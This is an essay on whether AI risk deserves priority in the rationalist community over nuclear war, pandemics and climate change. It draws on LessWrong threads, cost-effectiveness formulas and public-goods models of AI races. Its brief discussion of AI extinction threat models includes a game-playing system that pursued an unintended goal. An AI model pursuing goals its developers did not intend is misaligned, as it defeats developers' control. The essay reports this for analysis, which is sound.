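# Should AI risk dominate the agenda of the rationalist community?

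## The rationalist community and the dispute over its agenda

The rationalist community is a social and intellectual movement that formed around LessWrong, a web forum about how to reason and decide well. Its members share an interest in probability, cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) and threats to the survival of humanity. They give artificial intelligence (AI) more attention than other such threats, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Critics think this is a mistake because those three threats have well-understood mechanisms and have already done harm. They add that people with technical training may lack the skills for problems that are fundamentally political. Defenders reply that few other people work on making AI safe, and that the work suits rationalists' skills.

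Effective altruism, a separate movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good, overlaps with the rationalist community in members and interests. Effective altruists are united by the routine practice of comparing causes, often by asking how large a problem is, how solvable it is and how few people work on it. Rationalists share a set of ideas about thinking. According to the *Rationality community* page on the EA Forum, effective altruism's own discussion site, these include Bayesian epistemology (using probability to revise beliefs as evidence comes in), cognitive bias and existential risk. Figures about effective altruists' donations or careers therefore do not necessarily describe rationalists.

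### LessWrong and the Singularity Institute

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog started in November 2006 and written mainly by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky founded the forum in early March 2009, according to the EA Forum's history of the site, and posted his old blog essays there, grouped into "sequences" to be read in order. The blogger Scott Alexander joined soon afterwards. Around 2013 he and Yudkowsky moved most of their writing elsewhere, and by 2015 activity had dropped to a fraction of its peak. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017, and activity recovered. Threads from 2010 and 2020 may well therefore record the views of different people.

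Yudkowsky was also a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The LessWrong post *Other Existential Risks* (2010) reproduces the institute's mission statement from that time. The institute expected humanity to create a powerful AI "in the coming decades" and aimed to ensure the development of "friendly" AI that would benefit everyone, prevent unsafe AI from causing harm, and encourage rational thought about the future of the species.

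The forum served that last objective. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009), Yudkowsky wrote that many causes need supporters who are a little more rational than usual, and that the institute was an extreme case. After years of slow progress, he had given up arguing for it directly and turned to "the job of creating rationalists". By his own account, AI came before the community.

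Yet he at first kept AI off the site. *Topic That Must Not Be Named*, a page on LessWrong's wiki, records that he imposed a moratorium until the end of April 2009 on discussing the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind. Members began calling these the topics that must not be named, and some extended the joke to the institute. The moratorium lasted less than two months. Some members wanted a longer-lasting separation and suggested a sister site for AGI, or flags that would let readers hide threads about friendly AI in the same way as threads about libertarian politics.

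Yudkowsky's post on common interests appeared on 29 March 2009, while the moratorium was in force. (The current text uses the name MIRI, which the institute adopted later, so the post has since been edited.) He argued that supporters of atheism, marijuana legalization and safe AI would all gain from having more clear thinkers, so each group should help produce them and accept that many would go on to work for other causes. In return, everyone would keep quiet about which cause deserved priority, except in venues set aside for that debate.

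He anticipated the objection that a dollar given to one cause cannot go to another. He answered that people keep separate mental accounts for different kinds of giving rather than calculating expected value, and that their willpower runs out before their money does, so hearing about one more cause may raise the total they give. He also expected that a cause with a strong case for being neglected would attract investment until its marginal returns fell and it no longer stood out. He offered no data for these claims about human behaviour.

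When MinibearRex (2013) reposted the essay for discussion as *[SEQ RERUN] Rationality*, a commenter objected to the bargain, arguing that silence about priorities mostly helps the projects that break the silence. The commenter wrote that a person who believes a project is the best has good reason to promote it and criticize the others, and that a ban on comparison is just what somebody with a bad project would want.

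### Existential risk and the meaning of "agenda"

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. A nuclear war that killed a third of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but existential only if the survivors never recovered. Someone who cares mainly about existential risk can therefore rank AI above nuclear war while agreeing that nuclear war is more likely to kill a billion people.

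Even with the definitions settled, it can be hard to say how much risk to attribute to a given threat. LessWrong members once debated a hypothetical in which a perfect solution to climate change would lower the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. One point came from heat so severe that society stops functioning, and the other nine came from refugee crises and international tension that end in nuclear war. The member who posed the puzzle attributed all ten points to climate change, because that is how much safer the world would become. Another at first attributed only one, since the measures that cut emissions have little in common with those that prevent wars, but he changed his mind once it was clear that solving climate change would really remove the other nine. Others wanted to reserve the term "existential risk" for threats that could kill everybody directly, and climate change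 looks much smaller under that definition.

The word "agenda" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to how a community divides at least three things among problems: its discussion, its money and its working time. These divisions can differ. Members of a forum where nearly every post concerned AI could still send most of their donations to malaria charities. The trade-offs differ too. A new post about AI takes nothing away from an old post about pandemics, though it may compete for readers. Whether donations to one cause reduce donations to another largely depends on whether Yudkowsky was right about mental accounts. Careers are the hardest to divide, since a person who spends one on preventing nuclear war cannot also spend it on preventing pandemics. Crowding out occurs when attention or resources for one problem fall because another receives more. A critic who says that AI dominates the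 rationalist agenda, and that this harms other causes, is making two claims, and each could be true of discussion but false of money.

### The dispute on the forum

By 2010, LessWrong members had begun to remark on the absence of climate change from the site. One commenter, replying to an essay that urged readers to take their own ideas seriously and follow them to their consequences, was surprised that climate change and the loss of species rarely or never came up. Another member guessed that doubts about climate change fit with other contrarian opinions common on the site, so people thought the subject deserved little attention compared with the existential risks they cared about. He stressed that he was speculating and said he could not say much more without breaking the forum's rule against current politics.

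The most thoughtful contribution to that exchange came from a newcomer who had assumed that the idea of existential risk was a generalization from climate change. She reasoned that if society should plan for the unlikely case of very severe warming, it should plan for asteroids, engineered diseases and hostile AI for the same reason. She was surprised to find climate change missing from the site. Her charitable explanation was that people there specialized in AI and left alone subjects they had no training in. But she thought they were missing something, because people have long planned for floods, and those who worry about newer dangers could learn from that experience.

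*Other Existential Risks*, from the same year, turned the complaint into a demand for evidence. Its writer, a LessWrong member, took the Singularity Institute to be claiming that an organization like itself could best prevent existential catastrophe by working on AI. Any argument for that claim, he wrote, has to compare the expected effect of work on AI with the expected effect of work on other risks, in numbers, and he knew of no such comparison from the institute. He then went through the reasons that members usually gave:

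- Superhuman AI may arrive within decades. He agreed that this would settle the matter if true, but he had seen no detailed case for it.
- A friendly AI would protect humanity from every other threat. It might also come too late, he replied, and people would have to survive the other threats without its help in the meantime.
- Risks from advanced technology get less attention than other risks. He doubted this, and added that a problem may attract little attention because people know that nothing can be done about it.
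- Nuclear war and resource shortages would probably not kill everybody. That missed the point in his view, since an event that permanently closed off a much better future would count as existential even if people survived it.

A commenter answered the point about attention by arguing that governments spend money on disease countermeasures and preventing nuclear war because of smaller, likelier disasters, and that protection against extinction is a by-product. Research on AI risk had barely begun to benefit from this kind of spending. The distinction is useful to later defenders of AI work. The writer himself concluded that nobody yet had enough information to rank the risks with confidence, and that it was best to gather more about all of them. In 2014 he added a note saying that the institute had changed a great deal and that his criticisms no longer applied to it.

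Around 2014 a member offered a less flattering explanation for the focus on AI, suggesting that each group favours its own danger. Asked for the greatest threat to humanity, environmentalists will name warming or pollution, leftists may name inequality, and many people on a forum full of programmers will name AI. He said one of these groups might be right, but he would treat all their answers with caution. Others checked his premise against the community's own census, in which engineered pandemics ranked above AI, even among computing professionals. Another reply accepted that every group favours its own danger, but argued that the world is most likely to ignore the smallest group's concern, which is a reason to join that group.

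Climate change came up again in a thread from around 2020. The person who started it had read more than 300 newspaper articles for a master's thesis on media coverage of the subject, and could not understand why so many users seemed unconcerned. Most of those who replied accepted that warming was real and harmful. They gave other reasons for not focusing on it, saying that it already had plenty of money and attention, that it was unlikely to cause extinction, or that they had no special ability to help. One argued that strong AGI might be imminent, that if so it outweighed every other large concern, and that he had some chance of influencing how it went but almost none of influencing the climate.

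Another contributor changed his mind while writing his answer. He first thought climate change was too popular a cause for extra work to do much good. By the end, he had noticed that a cause can get publicity without getting useful effort, and that helping poor countries prepare for a hotter world might be badly neglected.

The undated thread *Why focus on AI?* probably came later, since one reply links to an earlier answer about climate change. One respondent, who did not worry about AI, suggested that the focus might have three causes unrelated to the size of the danger. People can hold opinions about AGI without feeling ignorant, because nobody knows much about it. A sceptical public gives them somebody to argue with. And the more a community talks about a subject, the more it finds to say. These causes would explain a great deal of talk about AI, but they explain less well why somebody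 would give money to the problem or change careers for it.

### The arguments in brief

People who would put nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change ahead of AI argue that the evidence for these threats is stronger. Scientists have studied how they work for decades, and people can check whether a given measure reduces the danger. The case for danger from advanced AI depends on a series of estimates that rely on one another, which a LessWrong member in 2010 compared to a castle in the air. On this view, a community that prides itself on following evidence should hesitate before putting AI first. The known threats could also strike before advanced AI is available to help, and each can make the others worse, as when a failed harvest raises the chance of war. Even well-known problems may not get competent work. Far more people make decisions that affect the climate than AI, so a movement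 that teaches better decision-making might influence more people by working on climate change.

Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that rationalists are the people to deal with it. They see much of the danger as a coordination problem, in which all parties would gain from acting together but each has reason not to act alone. A company or country that slows its AI work for safety may lose ground to one that does not. Solving this problem takes treaties, laws and coalitions, and talent for mathematics or programming is no evidence of talent for these. *Other Existential Risks* gives the example of Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, who left his research institute in 1970 and founded an ecological group out of concern for human survival. His colleague Pierre Cartier, who shared many of his positions, called him "politically illiterate"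 and recalled having to explain to him what a runoff election was. LessWrong's rule against current politics may make this weakness worse by depriving members of practice at the kind of argument they would need to win.

Defenders of the focus on AI consider how much one more person or dollar would add. Many people already work on pandemics, nuclear weapons and the climate. When Yudkowsky started LessWrong, hardly anybody worked on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, and *Why focus on AI?* claimed that a significant portion of the world's AI risk researchers still belonged to the community. This is an argument from neglectedness, which measures how little money and labour a problem receives relative to its importance. Defenders also appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work that requires them to give up the least elsewhere. A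 programmer can move into alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, far more easily than into virology. If every group took up the serious problem that suited it best, the world would cover more of these problems, and a community of programmers that talked mainly about AI would be doing its share.

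## Theory: comparing threats by size, neglect and what extra work achieves

The argument from neglectedness has a mathematical form, which makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. The method that effective altruists use to compare causes dates from around 2013, when Holden Karnofsky developed it while looking for promising causes on behalf of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt made the method quantitative in late 2014. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, adopted his version. To find how much good one more dollar or worker does, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* multiplies three quantities:

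- Scale is how much better the world would be without the problem.
- Solvability is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve.
- Neglectedness is how much one more dollar adds to existing effort, as a percentage.

For a threat of catastrophe, let p be the probability that it happens, f the share of that risk that doubling spending would remove, and S the world's current annual spending on reducing it. Assume that returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk. Going from $1m to $2m then achieves as much as going from $100m to $200m, so each dollar in the larger step achieves a hundredth as much. If two threats would do equal harm, the value of an extra dollar spent on either is proportional to p × f / S.

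### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Threat A has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and threat B a 0.5% chance. The world spends $200m a year on A and $40m on B. Doubling the spending on either threat would remove 2% of its risk. A is ten times as likely as B to cause a catastrophe but receives five times as much money, so an extra dollar does twice as much good on A. An extra million dollars a year would lower the chance of a catastrophe from A by about 1 in 140,000 and from B by about 1 in 280,000.

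Now suppose donors raise spending on A to $2bn. An extra dollar then does five times as much good on B, even though A is still ten times as likely. A community that was right to favour A when A was obscure could therefore be wrong to keep favouring it.

The best way to divide a fixed budget is to make the last dollar spent on each threat equally useful, which here means spending ten times as much on A as on B. A would dominate a $240m budget, getting about $218m, but B would still get about $22m.

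This ten-to-one ratio applies to the whole world's spending, and a community controls only a small part of that. If the world spends $200m on A and $40m on B, the community should put its first $200m into A, which brings A to $400m, ten times as much as B. If the world already spent $2bn on A, the community should put its first $160m into B. A small group can therefore be right to concentrate on one threat even though the world as a whole should fund both.

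### Whether returns are logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt defends the logarithmic assumption for fields that contain many dissimilar problems. People tend to solve the easy and valuable problems first, so further progress takes more resources. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. Drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern, though he accepts that it may have other causes. He expects the rule to fail at the very beginning of a field, when returns may be higher. AI safety is a young field, and one study of leading contributors to research found a square-root pattern in young fields and a logarithmic pattern in mature ones.

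According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) assumes logarithmic returns by default, but it modelled GiveWell's returns with a curve on which the value of an extra dollar falls much more slowly. The table applies each curve to the invented example, keeping the starting point at which an extra dollar does twice as much good on A.

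| Returns to spending | Value of the next dollar after a tenfold rise in spending | Advantage of B once A receives $2bn | Best split, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1/10 of what it was | 5 times | 10 to 1 |
| Square root | 1/3.2 | 1.6 times | 20 to 1 |
| Open Philanthropy's curve for GiveWell | 1/2.4 | 1.2 times | 32 to 1 |

When the returns to extra work fall more slowly, the case for concentrating on the likelier threat is stronger, and it matters less that the threat has become popular.

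*Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of 80,000 Hours' method, argues that for some problems returns may not fall at all. If an AI that is almost aligned still causes a catastrophe, most of the benefit of alignment research arrives when the research is complete, and every hour of necessary work is equally valuable. But nobody knows how much work is necessary. If it could take anywhere between ten and ten million years of labour, each doubling of effort has roughly the same chance of being enough, so returns are again logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt reached a similar result for single problems of unknown difficulty.

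The essay is more persuasive when it objects that effective altruists dismiss climate change merely because it is not very neglected. A large S reduces the value of an extra dollar, but a large enough p or f can outweigh that effect.

### Whether anyone knows what work on AI achieves

80,000 Hours considers solvability the hardest of the three quantities to score, because it requires a prediction. Decades of spending on malaria give some idea of what the next dollar will achieve, but alignment research needs new techniques, so its score comes from judgement. The organisation's solvability scale runs from 0.01% to 100%, a ten-thousandfold range, so a difference in solvability could easily outweigh a tenfold difference in p.

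*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues that the real range of tractability is much narrower if returns are logarithmic. Its example is someone who accepts that one cause is 300 times larger than another but replies that it may be 100 times harder to make progress on. The post argues that this person must believe that the smaller cause is unusually easy, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that no feasible plan exists for the larger one. A critic who thinks nobody has a workable plan for controlling superhuman AI can accept this argument and still give f a tiny value.

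The value of f could even be negative. In Pierson and Gibert's *David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast *Bio(un)ethical*, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that lobbying over existential risk from AI had provoked a backlash against all AI regulation, including rules on fraud and deepfake pornography. He also recalled that Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to build superhuman AI, which he then saw as the only protection against self-replicating nanotechnology, and later came to think that such AI would kill everybody. On that account, the institute's first donors paid for work that its founder now considers dangerous. This kind of mistake does more harm when p is large.

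### Extinction compared with catastrophe

The example assumed that A and B would do equal harm, but some disasters would leave survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Pierson and Gibert quote, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, which implies that preserving the possibility of future generations has enormous value.

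Suppose, again with invented figures, that two disasters each have a 5% chance of happening. The first would kill all eight billion people. The second would kill five billion and then lead to extinction in one case out of fifty. The second is about 63% as bad as the first for someone who counts only the deaths of people alive today, but about 2% as bad for someone who thinks extinction is a thousand times worse than five billion deaths.

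Nuclear war resembles the survivable disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that a full-scale nuclear war over a century is fifty times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by one. So Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, expect that a policy devoted to the distant future would shift some money from nuclear weapons to AI and pandemics. They also cite a 2019 survey in which only 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

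Longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, build on views like Parfit's. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill calculated that lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would save far more lives, in expectation, than the best programmes for distributing malaria nets. Thorstad (2023) replies in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such calculations treat a reduction in risk over a short period as a reduction over humanity's whole future, and leave out both the other dangers that would remain and how populations actually grow and shrink.

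Arithmetic shows why the remaining dangers matter. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity will survive four more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 1% in every century, removing all of this century's risk raises the average from 99 centuries to 100, which is also a gain of one century. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) found across a range of models that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it.

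The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk falls steeply after this century and stays low, surviving the century would secure a very long future. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, adds that even a constant risk might be much lower than the 0.1% a year used in some calculations. Humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years at a constant annual risk of 0.1%, and about 10,000 years at 0.01%.

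The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that a 1% chance of a long, safe future is enough to make the stakes very high. On his blog, in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), Thorstad objects that anybody can invent a scenario with enormous stakes and give it a 1% chance. The most valuable futures require the risk to fall ten-thousandfold or more within a few centuries and stay that low for perhaps a million years, and he sees no reason to start by giving all of this a probability as high as 1%. Chappell replied in the comments that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad cannot treat his own starting point as the default. Thorstad is right that large stakes cannot replace evidence, but a confident estimate of almost zero needs evidence too. The dispute matters most when comparing AI with nuclear war and climate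 change, and less when comparing it with engineered pandemics, since longtermists fear extinction from both AI and pandemics.

### Estimating p without a precedent

Thorstad also doubts that anyone can estimate p for AI. He told Pierson and Gibert that effective altruists had examined asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war and found each unlikely to cause extinction. Their estimates of the total risk stayed high, but most of it now came from engineered pandemics and AI, where the evidence is weakest. He calls this "regression to the inscrutable". He argues that ruling out causes should lower the total unless there is separate evidence that the total is high. Similarly, finding the first 49 of fifty sentences true is a reason to trust the fiftieth, unless the reader already knows that one of the fifty is false, in which case it must be the last.

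He does not accept surveys of forecasters as separate evidence. Their answers vary widely, and when the true probability is tiny, anyone who gives a high number pulls up the average. Good forecasters have shown their skill over periods of up to about two years, which is little evidence that they can predict a century ahead. He prefers to use ranges of probabilities, or to plan for several scenarios without probabilities. In the invented example, if p for threat A could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%, an extra dollar on A could do twice as much good as a dollar on B or only a fiftieth as much.

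Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the EA Forum, noticed the same pattern but concluded instead that AI might rank first mainly because it is hard to analyse. When people first hear of a possible threat to human survival, he wrote, they may reasonably give it something like a 10% chance of ending badly by default. For most such threats, a better understanding would reduce the worry. Climate change, for example, can be studied with tested models and records of past temperature changes. Research on misaligned AI had to rely on analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of systems that might differ greatly from later ones, so it left the initial worry unchanged.

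He still thought it could be rational to focus on AI. Someone can expect clearer thinking to show that the danger is small, but recognize that it might show the danger to be much greater. Until they know the answer, they can reasonably act on the average of those possibilities.

Garfinkel and Thorstad disagree about whether past false alarms are evidence about AI. If people overestimated earlier threats because of a general habit of alarm, those mistakes are a reason to lower p for AI too. If each overestimate had its own cause, those mistakes are weak evidence about AI. Some evidence also comes from AI systems themselves. Shulman and Thornley describe a system that learned to play a video game whose goal, a coin, lay at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the system kept heading right. This shows that training can produce a goal the developers did not intend, but not how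 likely such goals are to cause a catastrophe. Researchers can keep collecting such evidence as systems improve, so AI may become easier to analyse than it was when Garfinkel wrote.

### Threats that make one another worse

The formula treats threats as separate, and some critics think this makes any ranking misleading. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the script of a talk at an effective altruism conference in Rotterdam, describes a deadly pandemic that spreads through international trade, leading governments to restrict transport. The restrictions and climate change together cause famines, and civilization collapses, although neither would have been enough alone. The speaker recommends studying what makes societies vulnerable as well as the hazards themselves, because reducing vulnerability can also remove a danger, just as treating a peanut allergy removes the danger from peanuts.

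In a hypothetical on LessWrong, climate change leads to nuclear war. *Longtermists should take climate change very seriously* places this path in South Asia, where heat, floods and water shortages could drive mass migration within and between nuclear-armed countries. Governments coping with disasters, or angry about who caused them, may also be less willing to cooperate against biological weapons. Conflict between great powers can likewise raise several risks, for example by intensifying the race to build AI.

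Commenters replied that this argument would make almost anything that weakens governments an existential risk, and that climate change already receives far more money. Suppose that climate change, with all its indirect effects, is as great a threat as A in the invented example, with a p of 5% and an f of 2%, but that the world spends $200bn on it. By the formula, an extra dollar then does a thousandth as much good there as on A. Finding more indirect effects could raise p at most twentyfold, to 100%, which is too little to close that gap. A contributing cause can therefore be very important and still be a poor choice for a small group to work on.

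The author accepted that AI safety and biosecurity are usually more urgent, but argued that some climate projects could still compete with them. Research on how a hotter world might lead to nuclear war, for example, could be cheap and neglected. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones. Comparing alignment research with the whole of climate change is therefore biased towards AI. Interactions between threats give rationalists a good reason to look for neglected projects outside AI, but a weaker reason to join the general effort to cut emissions.

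### A case that does not depend on distant generations

Shulman and Thornley, who favour more spending on catastrophic risk, avoid the dispute about future generations by using the methods that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They consider government measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400bn over a decade. The costs they itemise come to about $320bn, with up to $10bn each for AI and nuclear weapons and nearly all the rest for pandemics.

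Shulman and Thornley assume that these measures would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, each person would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such an event. The measures would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7m, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, which gives $1.27 trillion. They assume that the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646bn. About 80% of that would go to Americans alive today.

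The calculation depends on p and f, but not on counting distant generations. The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, and the measures would fail this conservative test if the true figure were below about 0.06. Shulman and Thornley start from a combined risk of about 1.85% per decade. If the real risk were a hundred times smaller, a reduction of 0.1 points would be impossible.

The pandemic measures have firmer support. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost, even if no pandemic could ever kill five billion people. AI has caused no disaster of that size on which to base a similar estimate. The AI measures are much cheaper, though, so they need to achieve much less to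 be worth their cost.

### Investment that raises the danger

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI differs from other threats because so many people are working to make it more powerful. In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that nuclear war and bioterrorism are real threats that nobody should ignore. But investors do not put tens of billions of dollars into creating superviruses, they write, and private companies do not compete to build ever larger nuclear weapons. They compare AI companies to firms that make more money the further they enrich uranium, which would ignite the atmosphere at some unknown level of enrichment.

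If they are right, p rises as AI companies spend more, and the world's spending on safety has to be judged against that growth. The claim that AI would kill everyone past some threshold needs a separate argument, because the investment alone does not establish it. Energy companies also invest heavily in extracting the fossil fuels that warm the climate, so the contrast with AI is clearer for pandemics and nuclear war than for climate change.

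Heavy investment also affects f. Companies want AI products that do what customers ask, so they pay for some alignment research. 80,000 Hours expects extra money to achieve less where businesses have already tried many of the promising approaches. Donors who want to reduce the risk therefore have more reason to fund safety work that companies would not fund themselves.

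## Theory: technical skill and political coordination

The good done by an extra year of work depends on who does it, because people differ in what they can do, whereas an extra dollar does the same good whoever gives it. Defenders of the rationalist focus on AI rely on these differences in ability when they appeal to comparative advantage, and critics rely on them when they say programmers make poor diplomats.

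### Comparative advantage

Suppose a programmer can produce ten units of technical work in a year, or five units of policy work. An organiser can produce one unit of technical work or four of policy work. The programmer is better at both, but gives up two units of technical work for each unit of policy work, while the organiser gives up only a quarter of a unit. The programmer therefore has the comparative advantage in technical work, and the organiser in policy. If each specialises accordingly, they produce ten technical units and four policy units, compared with one technical unit and five policy units if they swap jobs.

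So the programmer should do technical work despite being the better organiser of the two. Defenders of AI work can therefore accept that some programmers are good at politics and still argue that they should do technical work.

They do require each kind of work to be useful without the other. Suppose companies will adopt a safety technique only if a law requires it, and legislators cannot require a technique nobody has invented. Success then equals the smaller of the two totals. If both people specialise fully, success is 4, because six of the ten technical units are wasted. If the programmer spends 40% of the year on policy, the pair produce six units of each kind and success rises to 6.

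In an intermediate case, each kind of work makes the other more valuable, but neither is strictly necessary. The table represents this case by multiplying the totals.

| How the two kinds of work combine | Success with full specialisation | Programmer's best share of time on policy | Success at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The totals add together | 14 | 0% | 14 |
| The totals multiply | 40 | 10% | 40.5 |
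| Only the smaller total counts | 4 | 40% | 6 |

Specialisation does almost no harm in the middle case, and does serious harm only when a shortage of one kind of work makes the other useless.

The damage is greater in a group made up mostly of programmers. If ten programmers and one organiser all specialise, they produce 100 technical units and four policy units, so success is still only 4. The group would do best if the programmers spent 64% of their time on policy, which would give 36 units of each. But if people elsewhere already produce plenty of policy work, the programmers should return to technical work. The right choice depends on which kind of work the whole world lacks, and a community cannot learn that by looking only at its own members.

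### Which threats need everyone to cooperate

Besides skill, the coordination argument concerns how many parties must act before anybody is safe. The economist Scott Barrett addressed this in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A public good is something that people can enjoy whether or not they paid for it, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Every country has a reason to let the others pay for it, and no world government can tax those that do. Barrett distinguished three types, according to whose effort determines the supply:

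- With a *single best effort* good, the supply depends on whoever does the most. An American charity funded the research behind both polio vaccines, and the whole world uses them.
- With a *total effort* good, the contributions add up. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so any country's cuts help.
- With a *weakest link* good, the supply depends on whoever does the least. Nobody has eradicated a disease while it survives in one country.

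Weakest-link goods can be hard to supply even when the technology exists and the returns are very large. Eradicating smallpox cost about $100m more than continuing to control it and saved the world about $1.35bn a year, a return that Barrett calculates as 459 to 1. Rich countries still gave very little beyond their compulsory contributions, and the campaign nearly failed.

Barrett's fuller scheme also includes *mutual restraint*, in which the supply of a public good depends on countries not doing something. *Friendly AI as a global public good*, a 2016 AI Impacts article that applies the scheme to AI, gives nuclear non-proliferation and bans on nuclear testing as examples. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) reconsiders whether the idea of global public goods helps with advanced AI, drawing on climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

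The types apply to particular tasks better than to whole threats:

| Task | Type of public good |
|---|---|
| Limiting or banning nuclear weapons tests | Mutual restraint |
| Securing nuclear materials | Weakest link |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Total effort |
| Discovering a vaccine | Single best effort |
| Eradicating a disease, or guarding against bioterrorism | Weakest link |
| Discovering an alignment technique | Single best effort |
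| Getting every developer of dangerous AI to use it | Weakest link |
| Holding back in a race to build AI | Mutual restraint |

A small, skilled group can hope to supply a single-best-effort good without persuading any government. This is the strongest theoretical reason for technical people to choose alignment research over emissions policy or arms control, but it applies equally to vaccine research. If one careless developer can still cause a catastrophe, publishing an alignment technique is not enough, and restraint in an AI race also becomes a weakest-link good.

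### How technical work can ease a political problem

Two treaties on the atmosphere show that technology and politics are hard to separate. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but the Kyoto Protocol did little to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's later book on global public goods, reports Barrett's explanation that Montreal imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out, while Kyoto bound only 38 rich countries and gave more than 150 others a reason to free-ride. Anomaly thinks this is incomplete, because the ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap and effective substitutes, whereas clean energy at the time cost far more than fossil fuels. Montreal's political success therefore depended partly on the substitutes available.

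A simple model of an AI race shows why it matters how much a country must sacrifice for safety. Suppose that when either of two racing countries slows down for safety, both gain 2, but the one that slows down gives up 3. If both slow down, each has a net gain of 1. If only one does, it has a net loss of 1 and its rival gains 2. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and neither gains anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a coordination problem. Now suppose researchers find a way for a country to provide the same safety while giving up only 1. Each country would then gain by adopting it even if the other did not, so no treaty would be necessary.

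An alignment technique that also makes AI products more useful might spread without rules, but one that makes them slower or weaker would still need them. Barrett similarly suggested that climate treaties focus on developing new technologies, because once enough countries adopt a technology, the rest may find it in their interest to follow.

The model also changes if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Suppose safety is worth 4 to each country, but only if both slow down, because either one could destroy the world by racing. A country that slows down still loses 3. Each country will then do whatever it expects its rival to do. Slowing down alone would lose it 3 without making it safer, but if both slowed down, it would be 1 better off than if it raced. Neither has a reason to cheat on an agreement it trusts the other to keep. Cooperation then depends mainly on whether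 leaders believe in the danger and can check what the other side is doing. Leaders who think they could win the race safely would still face the original dilemma.

Barrett argues that two countries can often enforce an agreement by threatening to abandon it, but that the threat weakens as more countries join, because carrying it out hurts all the countries that are still cooperating. If only two governments could build dangerous AI, an agreement might be easier to sustain than one on emissions, but it would become harder to sustain as the technology spread.

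### Where the objection leads

The claim that technical people are bad at politics weakens the case, sometimes made by the same critics, that rationalists should work on nuclear war or climate change instead of AI. Arms control and emissions cuts are at least as political as AI safety. If programmers lack political skill, moving them from alignment research into nuclear diplomacy would waste their technical skills. They might still contribute to vaccines or clean energy, but critics would have to show that they could do more good there than in alignment.

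The objection is more damaging to the focus on AI if AI risk is itself mainly political, because rationalists would then have chosen a problem for which they have no special talent. Nuclear war or climate change would not be a better choice, since the same lack of talent would hold them back there. It would suggest that they should learn political skills or pay people who have them. Rationalists could be right that AI is the most important problem and still spend most of their time on the wrong part of it.

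### AI as a technical problem

One alignment researcher, asked to compare existential risks, ranked alignment first partly because it is a single problem. He wrote that it has a fairly specific technical description and that a single solution may deal with all of it, though he acknowledged that there are also reasons to expect slow progress. If such a solution exists, a small group might find it, much as two research teams produced the polio vaccines.

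The team that runs LessWrong has claimed a more specific advantage. In *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), one of its members wrote that the community's culture of rationality gives it a comparative advantage in alignment. The writer argued that AI raises hard philosophical questions and political ones that "make people go funny in the head", that most online discussion of AI is confused, and that rationality is for problems nobody yet knows how to solve. The writer also mentioned a prominent AI researcher who disagreed that rationality was the key.

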